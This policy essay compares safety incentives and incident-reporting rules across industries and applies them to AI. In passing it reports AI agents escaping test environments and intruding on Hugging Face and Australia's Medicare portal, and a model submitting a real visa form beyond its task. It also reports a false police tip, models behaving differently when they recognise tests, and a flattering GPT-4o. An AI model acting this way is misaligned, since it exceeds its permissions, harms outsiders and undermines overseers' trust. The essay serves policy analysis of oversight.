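Mainstream airlines in the same region usually have statistically indistinguishable safety records, although in theory they should compete on safety. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* describes a model in which two airlines serve the same route and passengers differ in how much they would pay to avoid risk. If the airlines were equally safe and alike in other ways, they would undercut each other's fares until neither made a profit. Both do better if one offers safer flights than the other and charges more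 for them.

Savage's main explanation is that passengers can't tell which airline is safer. They can compare fares, legroom and timetables, but even professionals don't know exactly how training or maintenance reduces crashes. He cites an estimate that, between 2000 and 2007, the risk of death on airlines from traditional first-world countries was about 1 in 14 million per flight. If every fatal crash killed everybody on board, an airline with that risk and a million flights a year would have a fatal crash about once in 14 years, and an airline twice as dangerous would have one about every seven years. Over a decade, the safer airline would still have about an even chance of at least one fatal crash, and the more dangerous one would have about a one-in-four chance of none.

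Even a passenger who knew the true risks would pay little extra for the safer of these two airlines. Someone willing to pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death should pay only about 71 cents more. Many people dread flying and would pay more than that, but they would first have to know which airline is safer.

Passengers react to an airline's crash, but not for long. Savage reports that in American data from 1960 to 1985, an airline lost 10 to 15 per cent of one month's traffic after a crash, or about 1 per cent of a year's. In Taiwan, an airline that crashed lost about 22 per cent of its monthly demand for two and a half months, and demand for its rivals also fell temporarily by 5 per cent. An airline that advertised a competitor's crash might therefore frighten away its own customers. Savage adds that such advertising seems distasteful, so airlines hint at safety instead, such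 as by praising their experienced mechanics.

Large differences in safety are easier to notice. Airlines from the least safe group of developing countries had a death risk of about 1 in 800,000 per flight, and Savage thinks safety clearly affects competition on the routes they share with first-world airlines.

When American airlines agreed to share safety data instead of competing over it, most of them could not have used a better safety record to win customers anyway. AI developers might find a similar agreement harder to keep if customers could see which of them was safer. The airlines are therefore weaker evidence for a non-competition norm than its supporters suggest.

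An airline that says nothing publicly about safety can still be unsafe. If it is short of money, it can cut maintenance and keep charging the same fares, because passengers won't notice until something goes wrong. Savage cites a study of 35 American airlines in which a fall in profitability from average to one standard deviation below it was associated with a 7.5 per cent higher accident rate. The evidence was fairly weak, and no such relationship appeared among the largest airlines.

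### Four industries compared

The table separates everyday harms to AI users from rare harms to outsiders, because the conditions for competition differ between them.

| Condition | Cars | Airlines | Nuclear power | AI: everyday harm to users | AI: rare harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers bear the harm | Mostly. Crashes injure occupants, though heavy cars also endanger people in lighter ones. | Yes. Most crash victims are passengers. | Mostly not. Radiation endangers a plant's neighbours, whoever buys its power. | Yes. A user whose agent deletes the wrong files loses them. | No. The Hugging Face intrusion did not harm OpenAI's customers. |
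| Buyers can compare safety before purchase | Yes, for crash protection. NHTSA and IIHS publish grades. | Barely. Even professionals struggle to estimate an airline's crash risk. | No. Customers never see INPO's grades. | Partly. AILuminate grades chatbots but not agents. | No. Some models behave better when they recognise a test. |
| Failures are frequent enough to compare firms | Yes. One Swedish study used about 200,000 two-car crashes. | No. The safest group's death risk was about 1 in 14 million per flight. | No. A single partial meltdown led American operators to found INPO. | Yes. Every chatbot on MLCommons' list failed more than 0.1 per cent of its test prompts. | Not yet. OpenAI counted over 80 losses of control in testing, but there seems to be no comparable count for its rivals. |
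| One firm's accident doesn't frighten buyers away from the industry | Mostly. Volkswagen's scandal hurt other German brands but not carmakers from elsewhere. | Partly. Taiwanese airlines lost some passengers after a rival's crash. | No. Public support fell sharply after Three Mile Island. | Probably. A user let down by one chatbot can try another. | Doubtful. Further break-ins could discredit every developer. |
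| Rivals can copy fixes without copying the product | Yes. Nearly every car now does well in the small overlap test. | Usually. Airlines fly similar aircraft, so a better procedure can suit several of them. | Yes. A warning from Davis-Besse could have helped Three Mile Island's operators. | Sometimes. A filter improved Mistral Large's grade without changing the model. | Sometimes. Sealing a test off from the internet reveals little about the model, but a change in training might. |
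| An independent body tests and detects failures | Mostly. NHTSA tests cars but missed the Cobalt's faulty switch. | Yes. Government investigators examine crashes, which are hard to hide. | Yes. The federal regulator shut Peach Bottom in 1987. | Partly. MLCommons tests chatbots, but companies in the industry fund it. | No. Hugging Face had to detect the intrusion itself. |

For everyday harms, the AI industry is much like the car industry. Users suffer the failures, testers can provoke many of them, and a developer that fixes them can hope to win customers. If developers promised not to compete on safety, they would have less incentive to fix these failures, with no obvious gain in return.

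Rare harms to outsiders look more like nuclear accidents, and nuclear operators chose to inspect one another rather than compete publicly on safety. But AI developers compete for the same customers, unlike most nuclear operators. Bhardwaj notes in Live Science that nuclear materials are also easier to count than algorithms, and that a nuclear plant is harder to hide than a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Neither competition nor goodwill among rivals therefore seems a reliable way to deal with these harms, which strengthens the case for compulsory reporting.

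### Restaurant hygiene grades

Restaurants meet most of the six conditions. Diners are the ones who get sick from unsafe food, and a public inspector can grade a kitchen before diners order. Competition over published grades should therefore be more likely to work for restaurants than in most industries.

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within two months Los Angeles County had begun issuing hygiene grade cards, which restaurants had to display in their windows once their city adopted the rule. Inspectors had scored kitchens for years, but diners had not seen the results. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie measured the effects of the cards using inspection records, tax data and hospital admissions. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score.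 Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5 per cent more than they would have with a B, and hygiene scores rose by about 5 per cent. Jin and Leslie also estimated that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 per cent.

Later evidence casts doubt on the estimate for hospital admissions. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital data back to 1983. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the cards were introduced, and that admissions were already falling as the outbreak faded. They also applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties and found the same apparent benefit, although those counties had not changed their grading.

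In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended the comparison with the rest of California but accepted that the fall in admissions was not significant against the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards' benefits might have spread to neighbouring counties. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) called this implausible because the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and admissions fell everywhere at once. They thought it more likely that the outbreak had ended after reforms to egg production.

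The dispute matters because Jin and Leslie used the fall in admissions to argue that hygiene scores rose because kitchens became cleaner, not because inspectors became more lenient. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still good evidence that grades affected sales, but the evidence that grades made food safer is much weaker.

Where diners see a restaurant's grade also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when Yelp, a review site, displayed San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions fell by 12 per cent for low-scoring restaurants relative to higher-scoring ones. Many restaurants withhold their grades when posting is voluntary. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that under a voluntary system in Maricopa County, Arizona, only 58 per cent of inspections led to an online grade, far below the nearly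 complete disclosure that the unraveling argument predicts when disclosure is free.

### Surgery report cards

Publishing hospitals' records may have harmed some heart patients, even though they have good reason to care about those records. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but doctors could see risks that the adjustment missed. A surgeon could therefore protect a good score by turning away the riskiest patients.

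In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. They followed elderly patients admitted with a heart attack, including those who did not have surgery, because studying only surgical patients would leave out anyone the surgeons had refused.

Dranove and colleagues found that bypass operations increased, but only among healthier patients. Hospital spending rose by roughly 3 to 4 per cent. Readmissions for heart failure among sicker patients rose by about 2.3 percentage points relative to healthier ones, on a base of 9.4 per cent. Sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have suited them better, but this did not make up for the harm. Among patients who had bypass surgery, the death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point, and a regulator who looked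 only at that figure would have judged the report cards a success.

Dranove and colleagues limited their conclusion to the short run. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, report that later reviews have been more favourable on average, though the underlying studies vary too much for a firm verdict. The concern about refused patients has persisted, and *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* calls such risk aversion the most consistently documented unintended consequence. It cites a survey in which 66 per cent of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to take a high-risk bypass patient than an equally risky patient whose outcome the state did not publish.

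A rating can mislead if the seller chooses which cases count towards it. NHTSA avoids this by choosing and crash-testing the cars itself. An AI developer graded on its incidents could improve its record by refusing difficult work, much as a robotaxi company could by driving only in quiet suburbs. Refusal might be the safe choice, or it might send those customers to a less careful developer.

### What competing carmakers pool

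Companies in the same industry can compete on safety and still share safety evidence. Carmakers compete on crash protection, but they also pool evidence on equipment such as automatic braking through the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). They do not use PARTS to share warnings about defects.

Some crashes are so rare that one carmaker may see too few to measure a safety system's effect, which gives carmakers a reason to pool data. But rarity doesn't explain why they leave defects out of the pooled data, since other carmakers would badly want to know about a rare defect in a shared part, such as the one in Takata's airbag inflators.

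A better explanation is that the safety information firms pool depends mainly on whether bad news would hurt all of them or only one. A finding that automatic braking does little for pedestrians reflects on the whole industry, whereas a faulty ignition switch embarrasses one company and may send its customers elsewhere.

The same explanation fits other industries. Nuclear operators tell each other about failings at individual plants because the public tends to blame all operators for an accident. Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information about ways of getting around safeguards, a problem that affects many models, but they need not report break-ins to their own models.

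However, a shared reputation doesn't always make firms careful. Jin and Leslie (2009) found in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to keep clean, but that franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's good name. Another, simpler explanation for what PARTS leaves out is that the law already makes carmakers report defects to NHTSA, so they have less need for a voluntary channel.

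### Which conditions law could change

The easiest condition for legislators to supply is an independent body with money to run tests and the power to demand records. They can also show buyers its findings, as Los Angeles did. But they can't make a dangerous tendency measurable if nobody knows how to test for it, and they can't solve evaluation awareness through legislation because it is a technical problem.

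Although the technology largely determines who gets hurt, the law can require developers to compensate outsiders for harm. This gives developers a reason to prevent that harm even when their customers don't care about it. Ratings can also count harm to outsiders, as Euro NCAP's stars do for pedestrians.

Whether rivals can copy a fix depends mostly on engineering, though patent and antitrust law affect what they may share. How often serious failures occur also depends on the technology. A law can still require firms to report near misses and how much people use their products, which would give evaluators more data to compare.

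Public fear is the hardest condition to change. Savage cites a 1978 study in which people rated 30 common risks and dreaded commercial flying more than handguns or motorcycles. They felt that a crash was certain to be fatal and that a passenger could do nothing to escape. Governments can't remove this fear by passing laws, but prompt and accurate reports could at least help people tell which company was involved in an accident.

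## What a car-style system for AI would need

An American carmaker that finds a safety defect has to tell a regulator, warn the owners and pay for the repair. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced AI models to tell a regulator, but only about a narrow set of serious failures.

### Three AI laws and the car rules

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, counts harm from a catastrophic risk as a "critical safety incident". It also counts loss of control of a model, and theft of or tampering with its weights, if someone is killed or injured as a result. Deception by a model counts if it raises the risk of catastrophe, unless it happened in a test designed to provoke it.

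Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or less if it threatens lives. The California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's public records law. Officials can share them with lawmakers, the governor and the federal government, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

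New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition but gives developers only 72 hours to report. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Developers don't have to report under it until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The report can be brief. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists its contents as the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally.

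When New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act, she described a reporting deadline that starts once the developer has determined that a critical safety incident has occurred, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The five-day deadline in car law has the same weakness, because it also starts only when the company makes its own determination.

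Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) calls the accompanying code of practice the EU's most detailed instrument on incident reporting. Signatories promise a first report within two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but Article 55 still applies to it.

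| | US car defects | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Article 55 and its code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Trigger | A safety defect, plus quarterly counts of claims and complaints | A critical safety incident | Same as California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law |
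| Deadline | Five working days after the maker decides there is a defect | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | NHTSA | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| What the public sees | Recall notices, and reports of deaths and injuries | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly report from 2028 | Nothing routinely |
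| What can stay secret | Warranty claims, complaints to the maker, field reports | Individual reports | Individual reports | Individual reports |
| Required remedy | Free repair, replacement or refund | None | None | The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Maximum penalty | About $139 million for a related series of violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

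eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* describes New York's penalties, and an encyclopedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, describes the state's 24-hour rule and yearly reports.

New York's deadline is shorter than the one for carmakers, but it applies to far fewer events. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so California's rule on loss of control did not cover it. The rule on deception might have covered it if the agents had misled OpenAI to escape its monitoring, but an agent can break out of a test without deceiving anybody. The European code comes closer to covering the attack because it includes cybersecurity breaches, though a company could argue that a model still in testing falls outside the rules.

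### The White House statement and its follow-up

In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI working group, responded to Anthropic's disclosures about its models by announcing that developers must report incidents immediately, repair the harm and cooperate with law enforcement. According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, it also warned that it would not tolerate late reports or weak remedies, but it did not specify any penalties. The announcement is not a law or regulation, so failing to report would not in itself be an offence, though agencies could still punish a developer under existing laws, such as those on consumer protection.

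A few days later the group asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance, which *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes in detail. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The definition excludes cases in which an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving, because the outsider is then the main cause.

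The visa applications submitted by Anthropic's model probably fit this definition. The company had told the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. The guidance also covers near misses and gives companies a way to report both kinds of event to the government. It describes what went wrong in 2026 much better than the definitions in the state laws do, but it is voluntary.

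The administration then became more conciliatory. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, reports that in November officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would be more willing to report them. However, CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, which relies on an official statement, describes legal protection for critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, so it is unclear whether a developer whose own agent had attacked someone would benefit. Michael was still working on national reporting standards then.

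### Bills in Washington and Canberra

Congress could turn the duty into law. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists the triggers, which include a model trying to evade human oversight or resist being shut down, even if nobody is harmed. The department would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours. Fines could reach $2 million, according to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов'язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026). Two advocacy groups, the Alliance for Secure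 AI and the AI Policy Network, support the bill.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would combine incident reports with reviews by independent organisations. It grew out of a larger draft that would also override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. The sponsors want a single national standard. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that this standard would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Critics quoted in Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* object that states would lose the power to pass stronger rules. If Congress replaced the state laws before a federal reporting system was working, developers could briefly have fewer duties than they do now.

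Australia's government promised to make AI breach reporting compulsory after an OpenAI agent entered its Medicare portal. It plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and create a regulator that can evaluate models and impose significant penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and admitted they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone.

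The review that the Australian government accepted recommends only that the government consider compulsory reporting within fixed deadlines, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. The review also raises the possibility of making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable measures to stop its model causing harm. Such an offence would give companies a strong reason to prevent incidents, but their lawyers might also advise engineers to write down as little as possible.

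### Minor failures and the power to investigate

Existing AI laws have no equivalent of the quarterly counts in carmakers' early warning reports. A regulator that hears only about deaths and disasters can't spot a pattern before the first disaster. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries track near misses systematically, but AI has no widely used system for doing so. They also cite a study of cloud services that run generative AI, in which people reported 38.3 per cent of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. Automatic monitoring by developers would therefore not be enough, and a regulator would also need a channel for public reports. California and New York provide one, but only for critical incidents.

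An early warning report for AI could count escapes from test environments, attempts to disable monitoring and actions outside an agent's permissions. It would also have to state how many tasks the agents performed. Suppose a developer's agents exceed their permissions 30 times in a million tasks one quarter, and 40 times in two million the next. The count has gone up, but the rate has fallen from 30 to 20 per million. Mengesha and colleagues would call this trend "mitigating", because use is growing while harm per use is falling. If the agents had exceeded their permissions 80 times in the second quarter, the rate would have risen to 40 per million and the trend would be "escalating".

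Their own case study shows that a simple count of entries can be misleading. They searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The two from 2024 each described one person. By their estimate, the 12 from 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, because some entries summarise many cases.

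Regulators also need the power to check what companies tell them. NHTSA can make a carmaker answer detailed questions about a suspected defect. California's incident reports go to an emergency management agency, and SB 53 gives that agency no comparable power to demand a developer's logs. The state's attorney general can investigate and sue, but usually needs some reason to suspect a violation first. The European Commission has broader powers. It can demand documents from developers of the most capable models and evaluate the models itself. It has been able to use these powers only since August 2026, so it has little record of enforcement.

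### Recalling a model

A developer can fix a hosted model far more easily than a carmaker can fix recalled cars, many of which never get repaired. The model's weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and customers send requests to them over the internet. Once the developer replaces the model, every later request goes to the new version without the customer having to do anything. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o this way within days.

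Governments can also cut off access to a hosted model. Semafor's *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, citing security concerns. A recall for a fault would rely on the same control over access, although this measure only restricted who could use the models.

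Withdrawing a hosted model can still disrupt a hospital or software company that has built its systems around one version, and the replacement may have faults of its own. A recall also doesn't undo what the model has already done. In July one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and switching it off would not have corrected the police file. A recall rule for AI would therefore need to make developers notify victims and help repair the damage, as well as change the model.

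None of this works for a model whose weights the developer has released. Anyone who downloads them can run a complete copy without contacting the developer. The developer can publish a safer version and ask websites to remove the old one, but it can't update or delete copies on other people's computers. Many users will also have modified theirs. New York's law lets developers explain the limits of what they know about an incident involving a version that somebody else has altered.

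Carmakers can find owners through vehicle registrations. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the sites hosting open models could report how often people download them. Regulators could use those counts to estimate how widely a faulty model had spread, but not to identify who had it. Most of the protection for released weights has to come from testing before release, because a later warning depends on every user choosing to act on it. Stolen weights pose the same problem, and a thief is even less likely to cooperate.

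### A rating that rewards prompt reporting

A safety rating could combine competition with reporting by including a company's disclosure record. Simply counting reported incidents, however, would penalize companies for being candid. Suppose two developers each have 30 incidents in a year, and one reports 24 of them while the other reports 4. A buyer who looked only at the reported totals would think the second developer was six times safer.

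A better rating would start with incidents that the rater can confirm through victims, suppliers or outside researchers, without the company's help. The rater would then check how many of these the company had already reported in full and on time.

| | Candid firm | Quiet firm |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 30 | 30 |
| Incidents the firm reported | 24 | 4 |
| Incidents the rater confirmed independently | 10 | 10 |
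| Of those, reported fully and on time | 8 | 1 |
| Disclosure score | 80% | 10% |

The quiet firm can't improve this score by reporting less, and neither firm gains by padding its total with trivial reports. The score should also include how long a company took to notice an incident. Anthropic detected the false police tip in late September and told the police in early October, which was fairly quick measured from detection but about two months after the model sent the tip. A rating that left out the time before detection would reward companies for weak monitoring.

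Nobody seems to have proposed exactly this scheme, but Bommasani and colleagues support the principle. They argue that competition can become a "race to the top" when companies have to publish safety information and outsiders verify it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) already asks developers about serious incidents for its index. OpenAI replied that it "continues to improve incident response programs", which does not show how fast it reported any particular incident. Supporters of a non-competition norm would probably oppose the scheme because it would give companies a new figure to use against their rivals.

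A more basic objection is that the score measures candour instead of safety. A reckless developer could have a hundred break-ins, report them all within a day and score 100 per cent. Raters would have to publish the disclosure score beside a separate grade for the product's performance, or require a minimum disclosure score for the top overall grade. The score would also be least reliable for incidents that leave no trace outside the company, because raters would rarely find any to check.

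### Keeping the rater away from confidential reports

Another design would have one body test products and publish grades, while a separate body collected confidential reports of incidents and near misses and circulated the lessons. The second body would not pass the reports to the rater, so a developer could admit an embarrassing near miss without worrying about its grade. Aviation has a similar separation, with NASA receiving confidential reports and the Federal Aviation Administration enforcing the rules. NHTSA, by contrast, both rates cars and punishes carmakers.

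In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) support combining mandatory and voluntary reporting. Hoefer reports that GovAI, a research organisation, also wants reporting systems to cover near misses and encourage early, candid accounts. The technology companies behind the proposed SAFE exchange want something like the confidential half of this design. Public Citizen has not taken a position on the proposal, but it opposed similar secrecy for carmakers' warranty data.

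The secrecy could do harm by allowing a developer with many break-ins on file at one body to get an excellent grade from the other, much as the Cobalt had good crash ratings despite a hidden defect. A collection of detailed reports on unfixed weaknesses would also attract hackers, and Pustozerova and colleagues list attacks on the reporting system among the risks.

Lawmakers could limit the problem by protecting only near misses and a company's own analysis of what went wrong. If an agent entered someone else's computer, the developer would still have to tell the victim and publish the basic facts. Hoefer points out that a candid report is as useful to a prosecutor as to an engineer, so the law might bar prosecutors from using the report itself as evidence but let them obtain the underlying logs. A company could then write an honest account without gaining immunity for what happened.

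### Auditors who compare reports with logs

Both designs depend on someone knowing what a company has left out, which an auditor with access to its internal records could estimate. Suppose a developer has reported 40 incidents. The auditor finds 20 incidents in a random sample of the developer's logs, and 15 of them match a report. The developer seems to have reported about 75 per cent of its incidents, so the true total is roughly 40 ÷ 0.75, or 53.

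With a sample of 20, that estimate is rough, and the true total could plausibly be from 44 to 79. The estimate is also too low if some incidents are hard for both the company and the auditor to recognise. But a developer that reported only 4 of its 53 incidents would struggle to pass.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a broader system in which auditors use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. They want continuous monitoring, periodic audits and extra reviews after serious incidents. Comparing incident reports with logs would fit into this system. Some contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business from the proposal.

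Auditing has unusually wide support. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both favour it, and the companies that signed the White House accord accepted outside auditors. Most of the opposition is to the measures proposed alongside it, especially the plan to override state laws. Companies may become less enthusiastic when they learn how much an auditor needs to see.

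The main weakness is that a dishonest company can alter or delete its logs. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They say the top two are not yet feasible. For now, an auditor could catch careless omissions more reliably than a deliberate cover-up like Takata's.

Companies may also delete logs without meaning to hide anything. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems require companies to keep logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually, because the earliest evidence could be gone before anybody notices. A law that relied on auditors would need to set a longer period and specify what the logs must contain, including the tools an agent used and any changes to its memory.

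Developers would normally pay for their own audits, so an auditor that found too many missing reports might lose the contract. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to observe a waiting period before taking jobs with companies they have audited. They also propose a body, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of American listed companies, that would supervise auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.
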